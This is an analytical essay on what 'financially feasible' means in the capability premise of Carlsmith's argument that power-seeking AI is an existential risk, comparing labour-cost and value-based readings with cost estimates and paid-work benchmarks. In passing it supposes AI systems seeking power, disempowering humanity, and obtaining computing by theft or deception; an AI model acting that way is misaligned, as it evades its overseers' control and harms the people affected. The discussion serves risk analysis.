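# What "financially feasible" means in the capability premise of power-seeking risk arguments

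## The capability premise and its undefined cost clause

The argument from power-seeking is one of the main arguments in AI safety for the view that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. According to the argument, people will build AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of objectives. Power over humans would help such systems achieve many different objectives, including ones their designers never intended, so some of the systems will seek that power and may keep it for good. Carlsmith (2021) gives a leading version of the argument, with six premises, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Thorstad (2026) criticises this version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

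The first of the six premises, the capability premise, is that by 2070 it will become "possible and financially feasible" to build AI systems of a certain advanced kind. Carlsmith never defines "financially feasible", the premise's cost clause. A definition matters because a system can be technically possible and still cost more than anyone can pay, and because one government may be able to afford a system that nobody else can.

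### The six premises

Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and gives it a credence, or subjective probability. The last column of the table shows the product of the credences up to and including each row.

| | Premise, in short | Credence, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build the relevant systems ("APS systems") | 65% | 65% |
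| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
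| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to about 5 percent, and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not strictly fit the premises. He treats these numbers as rough, and using his low-end and high-end values for every premise gives totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His note on the change gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the increase, if any, comes from the capability premise.

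### What an APS system is

The letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and Carlsmith explains each property separately.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at a high level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, war or politics. Many smaller systems can count as one, provided that together they come close to fully automating the tasks. This is a low bar by the field's standards. It requires less than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

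Agentic planning means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A language model does not qualify just because it writes a business plan on request, since it may not be producing the plan to advance any objective of its own.

The third property, strategic awareness, concerns how much of the world the system's model covers. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that understanding when it plans. AlphaGo lacks this property because it models only the Go board.

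Price appears in none of the three definitions. A system is an APS system because of what it can do, whatever it costs, and the economics of the capability premise sits entirely in the cost clause. (In a footnote Carlsmith does mention a sharper threshold that he personally favours, machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he does not make it a requirement.)

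### Training and inference

"The cost of building it" has a fairly clear meaning for a bridge but a less clear one for an AI system, because an AI system has two costs.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, computers run the network on an enormous number of examples and practice tasks, measure how far its output falls short of what the developers want, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the shortfall. They repeat this process, typically for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The result is a trained model, which in practice is a file of numbers that its owner can copy. The training cost is the cost of producing a model once, including the experiments that lead to it.

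Inference means running the trained model, and the inference cost is what that costs. Somebody pays it at every use, because chips must calculate with the model's parameters again each time someone gives it a question or a job. A language model does a new round of calculation for every word or fragment of a word it produces, so a long task with a lot of reasoning needs far more computing than a short reply. Copying the model file adds almost nothing to the training cost, but running a thousand copies takes roughly a thousand times as much computing as running one.

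Carlsmith does not separate the two costs when he discusses the capability premise. Readers therefore have to interpret whether the cost clause covers one or both, starting with his wording.

### Reading the clause closely

Carlsmith comes closest to explaining the cost clause at the start of his second section, on timelines, where he writes that for the risk to arise, it "needs to become possible and financially feasible for humans to build" dangerous systems of the relevant kind. The clause is therefore a precondition, since a power-seeking system that nobody can pay for harms nobody. On this reading, it excludes only the case in which engineers know how to make an APS system but nobody who might have to pay for it could afford to. The sentence doesn't require the system to make a profit, and whether anyone would want to spend the money seems to be a matter for the second premise, the incentives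 premise. But the next sentence doesn't mention cost. In it, Carlsmith says he will discuss how likely it is that humans "learn to create such systems by 2070", which is a question of know-how.

Financial feasibility appears to be a separate condition from technical possibility, so the capability premise fails if either condition fails. Carlsmith's appendix recasts the argument as a case for expecting things to go well, and the first premise becomes that it "won't be both possible and financially feasible to build APS systems", with a credence of 35 percent. The word "both" implies two conditions, though it is only one word in a list he gives without commentary, and a shorter list just above leaves it out. The ordinary sense of the original phrase also suggests two conditions, because a writer who meant only technical possibility would have had no reason to mention finance. The phrase could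 still be read as a single idea, something like "practicable", which would fit the slash in "possible/financially feasible" where Carlsmith states his own credence.

If there are two conditions, the 65 percent is a joint probability:

P(possible and affordable) = P(possible) × P(affordable, given possible) = 0.65

Both factors must then be at least 65 percent, but very different views about AI can produce Carlsmith's number. To reach it, someone who is 90 percent confident that APS systems will be technically possible by 2070 must be about 72 percent confident that they will be affordable if possible, while someone who is only 70 percent confident in the technology must be about 93 percent confident that it will be affordable if possible.

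His stated grounds suggest that he was thinking mostly about the technology. Carlsmith says the figure comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's investigations and on expert opinion, and he lists a few data points. Ajeya Cotra's model gives a probability of more than 65 percent for "transformative AI" by 2070. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 54 percent for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave a median probability of more than 30 or more than 50 percent, depending on the wording of the question, that machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" by 2066. As Carlsmith describes these milestones, only the last involves cost. The forecasts behind the 65 percent thus concern different events, and it is not clear that any of them is an APS system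 becoming affordable.

Which costs count also depends partly on the verb, and Carlsmith's verb varies. He uses "build" in the capability premise, "develop" in section 2.2, where he estimates the probability, and "create" at the opening of his section on alignment. He first states the incentives premise in terms of incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but when he later assigns it 80 percent he writes only "build". Most of this variation is probably meant to avoid repetition, but the verbs can imply different costs. Developing a system naturally includes years of research and failed attempts, whereas someone could take building it to mean only the final training run. Deploying it means running it in the world, which adds the inference cost.

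A laboratory might have just enough money to train an APS system and run it for a single afternoon. If the clause covers only building, this laboratory would satisfy it. But the fourth premise is about deployed systems that do over a trillion dollars of damage, so somebody eventually has to pay for a good deal of inference. Carlsmith does not say whether the capability premise includes that expense or only the incentives premise does.

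He gives no sum or comparison for the cost clause, though he is exact about money in the fourth premise. He specifies in a footnote that the trillion dollars there are 2021 dollars, and for scale he cites Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion) and Chernobyl (about $770 billion).

Leaving "financially feasible" undefined is defensible, but it can make readers' estimates hard to compare. Carlsmith says early on that he will focus on the second to fifth premises and say only a few words about the first. He does not think he has formulated any of the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios, and invites readers to substitute a different milestone of AI progress. A single reader can work through the whole argument by picking one meaning and sticking to it. But suppose one reader puts 80 percent on the capability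 premise while imagining a project funded by a national treasury, and another puts 40 percent on it while imagining a system that costs less than an engineer's salary. They may not disagree about AI at all. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that people who dispute a premise may not have the same thing in mind.

### How restatements treat the clause

None of the restatements of the premise considered here defines the cost clause. Thorstad keeps the clause word for word but labels the premise "Possibility", which describes only its first half. Among the ways he lists to resist the argument, the only one aimed at this premise is to doubt that systems powerful enough to disempower humanity can be constructed by 2070. One could equally deny the premise on economic grounds, by arguing that such systems would cost more than anyone could pay, but he does not raise this. The omission is hardly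 a fault, since his paper is about a different part of the argument, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but it shows how easily a careful reader can treat the premise as a claim about technology alone.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, omits the cost clause from its own version of the premise. Hadshar sets Carlsmith's premises beside her own claims in a table, quoting his first premise in full, and cautions that her claims are not identical to his. Her counterpart on timing is that the relevant systems "will be developed in the not-too-distant future". This claim doesn't mention cost, but it is stronger than Carlsmith's because it predicts that somebody will actually develop the systems, which implies that somebody will have paid for them. The table also has no counterpart to the incentives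 premise, and hardly needs one, since the same prediction implies that somebody will have a motive to develop the systems. Because the forecast combines technical possibility, affordability and motive, a reader who doubts it can no longer see which of the three the doubt is about.

Carlsmith had an opportunity to tighten the wording when he shortened his report. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith 2023) announced in March 2023 an edited text, less than half as long as the original, for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad, an editor of the volume, takes his list of premises directly from this later text, which he cites with the date 2025. He reports making two changes: adding labels and removing the "given the earlier premises" conditions. The first premise in his list refers to building "relevantly powerful and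 agentic AI systems", the same wording as in the abstract of Carlsmith's 2021 report. The cost clause was therefore unchanged in the revision.

In the conclusion of the shorter version, Carlsmith writes that he thinks it more likely than not that, within his lifetime, it will become possible and financially feasible "to create and deploy" powerful AI agents. This wording includes deployment in the cost clause, so inference costs would have to count. It is limited evidence, because the passage is a closing summary and the premise itself still says "build", but it suggests that he was not thinking of a system that someone trains at great expense and then cannot afford to use.

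### Four open questions

If a government trained an APS system for $400 billion in 2068, and each hour of the system's work cost $5,000 to run, Carlsmith's wording would not settle whether building APS systems had become financially feasible. In one sense it plainly would have, because the government paid for one. But a pharmaceutical company could not raise that sum, and for most kinds of work it could hire a person for far less than $5,000 an hour. To settle the case, a reader has to decide what must be affordable, to whom, compared with what, and by when.

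The cost clause could apply to the training run alone, the whole research programme behind it, or the system in use. If it applies to the system in use, the amount of use matters too. Running the system for a few hours on one decisive problem costs much less than running thousands of copies all year, and the fifth premise, that power-seeking disempowers humanity "in aggregate", is compatible with either.

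The only payer Carlsmith names in connection with the clause is "humans", so on a literal reading it would be enough if one sufficiently rich builder anywhere could afford it. But when he introduces the incentives premise, he asks about "relevant actors" and about incentives "on a widespread scale", and he later treats the number of relevant actors as a risk factor in its own right. If only one or two states could meet the price, the literal wording would be satisfied, but the number of relevant actors would be very small.

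The standard of comparison is the most open of the four. "Feasible" suggests a limit, which would make the test whether the builder can raise the money. "Financially" could also suggest an investor's test of whether the system's output is worth more than it costs. A reader who starts from Carlsmith's footnote on cheaper machines will compare the system's cost with the wages of the people who now do the work. The imaginary government's system passes the first test, fails the third for most jobs, and may pass or fail the second depending on how the government uses it.

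The capability premise does at least set a date, 2070. Carlsmith chose it because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true, and he says the main arguments do not depend on any particular period. But "become" implies a moment when the condition starts to hold, and for a cost condition that moment depends on the answers to the other three questions. The first builder able to pay may arrive years before an ordinary firm can afford to build, so the same history of AI could make the premise true by 2070 on one reading and false on another.

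## Affordable compared with human labour

An employer who already pays people for a piece of work can afford a machine that does it equally well for the same money or less. This comparison is the labour benchmark. For a single task it is an inequality:

C ≤ w × h

Here C is the AI system's cost per completed task, including the expected spending on all attempts and checking until one attempt succeeds. The right-hand side is the cost of paying a person to do the task, where w is the hourly wage of someone who could do it and h is the number of hours they would need. Dividing both sides by h gives C/h ≤ w, which compares hourly rates. The system passes if a human-equivalent hour of its work (the amount a competent person does in an hour) costs no more than the wage.

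Suppose a programmer on $50 an hour would need eight hours to repair a fault, so the human price is $400. Each attempt by an AI system costs $90, plus $40 for an engineer's time to check it, and half the attempts succeed. The repair then takes two attempts on average and costs $260, or $32.50 per human-equivalent hour, so the system passes. If only one attempt in four succeeded, the expected cost would be $520 at the same price per attempt, and the system would fail. The inequality doesn't include how long the system takes.

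The inequality deals with one task at a time, but the capability premise is about whole systems, so anyone who uses the labour benchmark to interpret the cost clause must also decide how many tasks a system must meet the benchmark for. The best-known version requires a very large number.

### Every task, better and more cheaply

That version comes from a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites with the date 2017. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A world in which machines did all research, engineering and military planning more cheaply than people, but cost more than human hairdressers, would not meet this definition.

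Forecasts of when this milestone will be reached are unreliable. Carlsmith lists median expert probabilities of over 30 or over 50 percent by 2066, but he also reports medians of only 3 and 10 percent for the "full automation of labor" by the same year. The experts thus thought the first event at least several times as likely as the second, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably take over every job. Carlsmith calls their views notably inconsistent and puts little weight on the specific numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that the researchers also expected machines to automate AI research later than they expected machines to do all human tasks, even though AI research is a human task. They add that later surveys have been more optimistic.

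In a footnote, Carlsmith nevertheless prefers a level of automation much like the survey's milestone to two other meanings of "human-level AI": a single system that is in some generic sense as intelligent as a human, and a single system that can do anything a given human can do. In footnote 22, he says he would choose this level of automation as a sharper threshold for advanced capability, but adds that he doesn't think it is "necessary for the threats in question to arise".

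The footnote doesn't specify which part of the threshold is unnecessary. Carlsmith may have been thinking mainly of its breadth, because the surrounding text is about how a system could be dangerous without matching humans at everything. On that reading, the cost clause could still include a narrower labour benchmark, under which a system would have to undercut people only at the tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. But he may equally have meant that the systems need not be cheap. He says that in defining advanced capability he erred towards conditions that are necessary rather than sufficient for risk. If he applied the same policy to cost, the capability premise would not include a price ceiling that isn't necessary for the threat.

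### Twenty-five dollars an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a dollar figure on the labour benchmark. They wrote their paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can train, quickly and without great expense, to do almost every task of economic or strategic value for about what a human would cost, or less. They call this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from systems that are equally capable but expensive. They list ten things that must happen for it to exist by 2043, and multiply the probabilities to get 0.4 percent. The lowest of the ten probabilities is the 16 percent they give to inference costs falling below $25 per human-equivalent hour, assuming that suitable algorithms exist and the systems can learn quickly enough.

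They chose $25 an hour to be generous. It is above the 90th percentile of human labour income worldwide, and they expected twenty years of economic growth to make such a wage more common. The $25 has to cover inference, a share of the training cost and, for physical work, the robot body. In one illustration, they allow about $8 an hour for each of the three.

Their calculation starts from the human brain, whose processing speed they estimate in floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOPS. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model was among Carlsmith's grounds for his 65 percent, had put the brain at about 10^15 FLOPS, assuming that each of its roughly 10^15 connections fires about once a second and that each firing counts as one operation. Carlsmith, in a separate study, had estimated 10^15 to 10^21. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue for the top of that range. They add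 about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because a living neuron is far more complicated than an artificial one. Researchers who tried to imitate a single neuron needed a network of about 1,000 artificial ones. They add about two more because a neuron could fire about 100 times a second and also computes when it doesn't fire. The result is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS.

An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, delivered perhaps 10^15 useful FLOPS, so one human-equivalent system would need between 100,000 and a million of them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a bulk rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, which brings the system's cost to between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. The cost of computing alone would have to fall by four to five orders of magnitude to reach $25 an hour. Because training and robots add to the cost, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the required fall at five or more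 orders of magnitude.

They expect chips to supply less than half of this. At the recent rate of improvement, about 27 percent a year, fifteen years of progress would make computing about 38 times cheaper, and they leave the last five years before 2043 for building enough of the resulting chips. They also expect electricity to become an obstacle. By their estimate, a million H100s use about $100,000 of power an hour, and physical limits on transistors make this hard to reduce. The rest of the fall has to come from software that does a person's work with far less computing than a brain. They consider the amount of computing needed very uncertain and spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, roughly a factor of ten apart, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computing or less to a hundred thousand times a brain's or more.

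The 16 percent comes from combining the two uncertainties in a grid. For chips, the paper assigns 50 percent to a tenfold improvement, 40 percent to a hundredfold one, and small probabilities to better or worse outcomes. If chips improve tenfold and the system needs 10^16 FLOPS, an hour costs about $2.50. This combination has a probability of 50 percent × 10 percent, or 5 percent. Adding up all the combinations at about $2.50 or less gives 15.6 percent, which rounds to the published figure. Combinations at about $25 evidently don't count as successes, which makes sense if the costs of training and robots have to fit under the same ceiling.

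The grid also allows a reader to change the ceiling and leave everything else alone:

| Highest acceptable price per hour | Probability by 2043 on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's distributions |
|---|---|
| $1 | about 6% |
| $10 | about 16% |
| $25, not counting combinations at the limit | about 16% |
| $30 | about 25% |
| $300 | about 35% |

Because the grid is coarse, the probability stays the same between $10 and $25, then jumps just above $25. In general, each tenfold increase in the acceptable price adds about ten percentage points, because it allows one more of the ten equally likely possibilities for software. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing would change the probability by about the same amount.

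### What progress can test

The claim about chips is the easiest to check over time, because it extrapolates a measured trend and manufacturers publish their prices and specifications. It also relies on plans that chipmakers had announced. But it accounts for little of the disagreement. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more than 99 percent sure that if human-cost AGI exists by 2043, the reason will be that it needs far less computing than a brain.

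The brain estimate is the weaker assumption, and AI progress in particular skills has already given reason to doubt it. Critics who replied to the paper argued that if driving takes about one percent of a person's brain, the estimate implies that a self-driving car needs 10^18 to 10^19 FLOPS. The self-driving cars on the road in 2023 used about 10^14, which is four or five orders of magnitude less. That gap is about as large as the whole improvement the forecasters say AGI requires. GPT-4 raised a similar difficulty, because it could already produce many kinds of text for much less than $25 per human-equivalent hour.

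One reasonable defence is that the cars of 2023 needed vastly more practice than a teenager and coped badly with unfamiliar places. They were therefore not doing everything a human driver does, and the missing abilities might be the ones that are expensive to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also don't claim that AGI must use as much computing as a brain. Their even spread gives 20 percent to systems that need less than a thousandth as much, a possibility they call extremely optimistic. Still, an even spread centred on a figure that is several orders of magnitude too high will give too little probability to systems that are cheap to run. The driving example seems to me a good reason to think that 16 percent is too low an answer to their question, but it can't show by how much, because driving is one job and their question concerns nearly all jobs. The measured hourly costs of AI agents provide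 a more direct test because they don't depend on any view about brains.

Even a correct figure could not be applied directly to the capability premise. Carlsmith's date is 2070, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100. Carlsmith also requires systems to excel at only some tasks, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require them to do nearly all tasks, including physical work.

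### Whose wage

People who agree on what an AI system can do and what it costs can still reach different conclusions about whether it is affordable, depending on the wage they compare it with. A hypothetical system that does competent legal and technical work at $60 per human-equivalent hour would cost more than twice as much as a worker paid $25 an hour, but half as much as one paid $120. An employer in one city might therefore replace its staff while an employer elsewhere had no reason to.

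Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a ceiling of $25 an hour, but they also say that a system would need to cost about $10 an hour to undercut rich knowledge workers and about $1 to undercut the world's median worker. The $10 figure is surprisingly low, as many professionals in rich countries earn several times as much. Their grid gives a probability of about 6 percent that costs fall to $1, compared with 16 percent for $25.

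There is therefore no single date at which AI passes the labour benchmark. As prices fall, a system undercuts the best-paid people first and the worst-paid last, possibly decades later. The survey definition is met only at the end of this process, when machines have undercut even the cheapest competent worker at every task. AI would begin to replace expensive specialists much earlier.

The workers relevant to the capability premise are probably close to the top of the pay scale. An APS system must outperform "the best humans" at tasks that bring significant power, so the natural comparison is with a leading scientist, military strategist or hacker. If the best chip designers cost $1,000 an hour, a system that matches them for $600 an hour passes the labour benchmark, though it costs 24 times as much as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow.

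Even $1,000 an hour may understate the cost of human labour, because that wage buys another hour from a leading designer only if one is free. There aren't 10,000 designers of that quality, so a government that wanted to hire that many couldn't, and its offers would mostly raise the pay of the few who exist. Chips and electricity are the only comparable limits on copies of a trained model. For a buyer who needs a lot of first-rate work, w in the inequality should be the cost of obtaining more such labour, which can be far higher than the going wage.

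Ordinary workers can sometimes make up for lower skill by taking more time. A large team of average programmers may eventually produce what one brilliant programmer would have written in a month, and their combined wages are then the cost of doing the task with human labour. But many tasks can't be done this way. A hundred average chess players voting on each move won't necessarily play as well as a world champion, and a team that works slowly may finish a military plan too late for it to be used.

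Some tasks are impossible for humans at any price. Suppose a system designs a working drug for a disease that has defeated every research group, and the run costs $50 million. No number of hours h would let a person do the same. One could treat the human price as infinite, so that the system passes whatever it costs, or treat the right-hand side of the inequality as undefined, so that the test gives no result. Either way, the labour benchmark doesn't limit the system's cost, and a buyer would have to compare the $50 million with what the drug is worth.

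This makes the benchmark an awkward interpretation of Carlsmith, because his definition of advanced capability requires a system to outperform the best humans. A system that only just outperforms them still has a fairly close human comparison. As its lead grows, and it presumably becomes more dangerous, human wages become a less useful guide to whether anyone can afford it.

### Expensive superhuman systems

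Critics of the paper also made the more basic objection that a superhuman system could be catastrophic even if it cost far more than human labour, so it makes no sense to require that the system be cheap when estimating existential risk. This objection applies to any use of the labour benchmark in an argument about catastrophe. The organisers had stated in the contest rules that they were really interested in the existential threat, so the critics thought that an expensive but dangerous system should have counted.

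Removing the $25 step raises the forecast from 0.4 percent to about 2.5 percent. Removing the requirement for cheap robots as well, on the grounds that a dangerous system could pay or persuade people to act for it, raises it to about 4 percent. Also removing the requirement for a massive expansion of chip and power production, because a few copies might be enough, raises it to about 9 percent. All three calculations leave Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's other numbers unchanged.

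Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate part of the objection. They divide scenarios of existential risk from AGI into two kinds. In the first, a system performs an exceptional feat once, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. In the second, AI does ordinary work on an enormous scale and people lose their place in the world. They concede that "cost is irrelevant" to the first kind, but they take the contest to be about the second, where the danger comes from large-scale deployment and the price matters.

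The best answer to the objection is that people use costly systems less. At $250,000 an hour, the lower of the two estimates for 2023 hardware, running one copy continuously for a year costs about $2.2 billion, and running a thousand copies costs about $2.2 trillion. At $25 an hour, a thousand copies cost about $220 million a year, which many companies could afford. The more expensive system also uses at least 100,000 chips per copy, so a thousand copies would need at least 100 million chips, and that many might not be available.

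Limited use should make several of Carlsmith's later premises less likely to hold. His argument requires deployed systems to do over a trillion dollars of damage and their power-seeking to disempower humanity "in aggregate". If only a handful of copies are running, something has fewer chances to go wrong, and fewer companies and armies depend on the systems. The owners of a machine that costs $250,000 an hour also have good reason to monitor it, though they might not understand what they see.

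However, the answer works only for dangers that grow with the amount of use. A thousand hours at $250,000 an hour would cost $250 million, which many governments could afford for a project they considered vital. A state might pay that much for the tasks in Carlsmith's definition, such as hacking and military strategy, whatever a human would have charged. A power-seeking system might also obtain computing power by theft or deception, and its owner's budget would then no longer limit how much it runs.

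An expensive system could also work on making AI cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it could make hardware cheaper quickly, because even superhuman chip researchers would face the limits on transistors and the years it takes to build factories. They are much less sure how little computing an AGI could need, and software that needed less could be copied to existing chips at once. If an expensive system found such software, its price might not restrict its use for long.

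So a high price makes some routes to catastrophe less likely but leaves others possible. This supports Carlsmith's statement that the threat does not require automation cheaper than human labour, and it counts against reading the cost clause as a comparison with the cost of human labour. Cost still matters, because a system too expensive for anyone to build poses no threat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training a human-level system on 2023 hardware would have cost between $700 billion and $70 quadrillion. The upper figure is hundreds of times the world's annual output, so nobody could build a system at that price.

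Passing the labour benchmark doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the system either. In one of their more hopeful cases, training costs $700 billion but adds only about $10 to the price of each hour of work, provided the developer spreads the cost over about 70 billion hours. That is the equivalent of 35 million people working full time for a year. The labour might be cheaper than a human's, but someone would have to find the $700 billion before the system did any work.

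## Affordable compared with the value created

When no human can do a task, a buyer can still compare a system's cost with what a solution would be worth. The value benchmark applies that comparison to every task. A system passes if the buyer expects its output to be worth more than it costs, whatever a human would have charged. Since the system may fail, the condition for a single attempt is:

p × V > c

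Here V is the value of a successful result to the buyer, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and c is the cost of making and checking an attempt. Dividing both sides of pV > c by p gives V > c/p, where c/p is the cost per completed task.

Suppose a solution to an engineering problem would be worth $1 million to a company, and no human team can find one. An AI system has a 20 percent chance of solving the problem each time it tries, at $50,000 a try. The company needs five attempts on average, so a solution costs $250,000, a quarter of what it is worth, and the system is affordable by this standard. The company would still break even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded. This assumes that the company can recognise a correct solution. If it can't, it may build something based on a wrong one, which could do the company more harm than good.

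### When the two benchmarks disagree

For work that people already do for pay, V is usually at least the human price, w × h, because employers would not otherwise hire them. A system that costs less than the worker therefore usually meets the value benchmark too. A system that costs far more than the worker may also meet it, but a buyer who can hire an equally good person for $400 won't pay $5,000 for a machine, even if the job is worth $1 million. Paying more than the human price makes sense only when the machine is faster or better than anyone available, or when nobody is available.

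Speed alone can make a system worth its price, even when human labour is cheaper. If a shop loses $100,000 for every hour its website is down, and an engineer paid $100 an hour needs four hours to repair it, the shop pays the engineer $400 but loses $400,000 during the repair. A system that makes the repair in five minutes for $5,000 costs more than twelve times as much as the engineer but saves the shop about $387,000 overall.

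Small improvements in quality can also be worth far more than wages. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, software that needs 1 percent less computing would save it $100 million a year, enough to pay a hundred engineers $1 million each.

In war and cyber security, an answer is often worth much more to whoever gets it first. A power company gains far more by finding a flaw in its own software before an attacker does than by finding it afterwards. A government paying for such work would probably weigh the price against the harm from a defeat or a blackout. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability covers much work of this kind, so for APS systems the value benchmark will often be the easier of the two to meet.

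V can be hard to estimate, though. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, that the model helped solve long-open mathematical problems. Mathematicians' pay doesn't show what the solutions are worth, since mathematicians working at that pay hadn't solved the problems. Theorems also rarely have buyers who would set a price, and the benefit to OpenAI may have been mostly publicity, or evidence that the model can do research.

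The value benchmark is stricter than the labour benchmark when output is cheap but adds little. Suppose a system writes a market report for $2, and paying an analyst to write it would cost $400. The system easily passes the labour benchmark, but if nobody reads the report, it isn't worth even $2. Extra reports also tend to add less as their number grows. A company that used to commission ten reports a year may gain something from an eleventh, but it will gain almost nothing from the thousandth, which it would never have paid an analyst to write.

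### Whose value counts

"Value" can refer to what the payer gains, what society gains or what the developer earns, and these can differ greatly. Take again the system that designs a drug in a $50 million run. Suppose the drug earns the pharmaceutical company a $2 billion profit, and patients gain another $8 billion in better health beyond what they pay. The system's developer charges the company $60 million. If a rival offers an equally capable system for $55 million, the developer will have to cut its price or lose the sale, although the drug is worth as much as before.

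The relevant value is the value to the payer, who decides whether to spend the money on running the system. The payer will count harm to other people only if they care about it or expect to answer for it. For example, a criminal group might spend $200,000 running a hacking system, extort $2 million with it, and cause $30 million of damage to hospitals. The system passes the value benchmark for the group because it brings in more than it costs them, even though society loses heavily.

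The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to build a dangerous system. Suppose it expects a profit of $5 billion and sees a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the profit. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $100 billion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, and building still looks worthwhile. Liability law can't fully correct this, because no court can collect $1 trillion from a $100 billion company. Regulation, insurance requirements or the developer's conscience might do so. A government that builds a system has more reason than a company to count harm to its citizens, though it has less reason to count harm to citizens of other countries.

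How much of a system's value the builder can weigh against its cost depends on how the builder plans to use it. A developer that only sells access gains only what its customers pay, so it may decline to build a system that would be worth far more to them than they would pay. A state or laboratory that uses the system itself can count the full value of the output.

In each case, feasibility depends on the value the payer expects. Investors who overestimate a system's value may fund it and lose their money, but the system will still have been built.

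### Benchmarks built from paid work

Several groups of researchers have tried to estimate the monetary value of what AI systems can do by testing them on work that people have been paid to do. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, with total payouts of $1 million. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that the leading models at SWE-Lancer's launch could not solve most of the jobs. That result dates from early 2025 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

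*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers more kinds of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations and are each based on a real piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's output with a human professional's. They weren't told which was which, but they may sometimes have been able to tell, because some models have a recognisable style. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the comparisons. By April 2026 the figure had reached 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's own results in *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

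In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues give each task a dollar value by multiplying the estimated time a professional would need by the median hourly wage in the occupation. This is w × h, the human side of the labour benchmark, so it doesn't measure value in the sense of the value benchmark. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour counts as $350 whether the client would lose $1,000 or $10 million without it.

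Actual prices are better evidence, because a client who pays $200 for a job presumably expects it to be worth at least that much. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 complete projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, with a total price of $143,991. They include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. (For a few dozen, the price is the creators' own valuation of their labour, not a client's payment.) Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent and its Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

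Fable 5's success rate was 15.8 percent, but the share of the money it could have earned may be different because project prices varied widely. The median project cost $200 and the mean $632.60, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also measure "dollars earned", the combined price of the projects a system completes. A client might also pay for work that fails the test. A failed floor plan, for example, may still save an architect an afternoon, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and redoing its work where necessary.

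GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval's comparisons but completes only 6.3 percent of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. This gap probably has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. GDPval provides all the necessary context and excludes work that requires extensive tacit knowledge or specialised proprietary software, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D modelling, video or design. GDPval's tasks are also shorter, averaging about 7 hours of human work compared with 28.9, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the freelance projects do not fall as human working time rises.

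One of the freelance projects shows how cheap output can appear more valuable than it is. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image from an image generator, but the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and misshapen. An automated judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' rate. A buyer who relied on such a judge would pay for a lot of work that was worth little.

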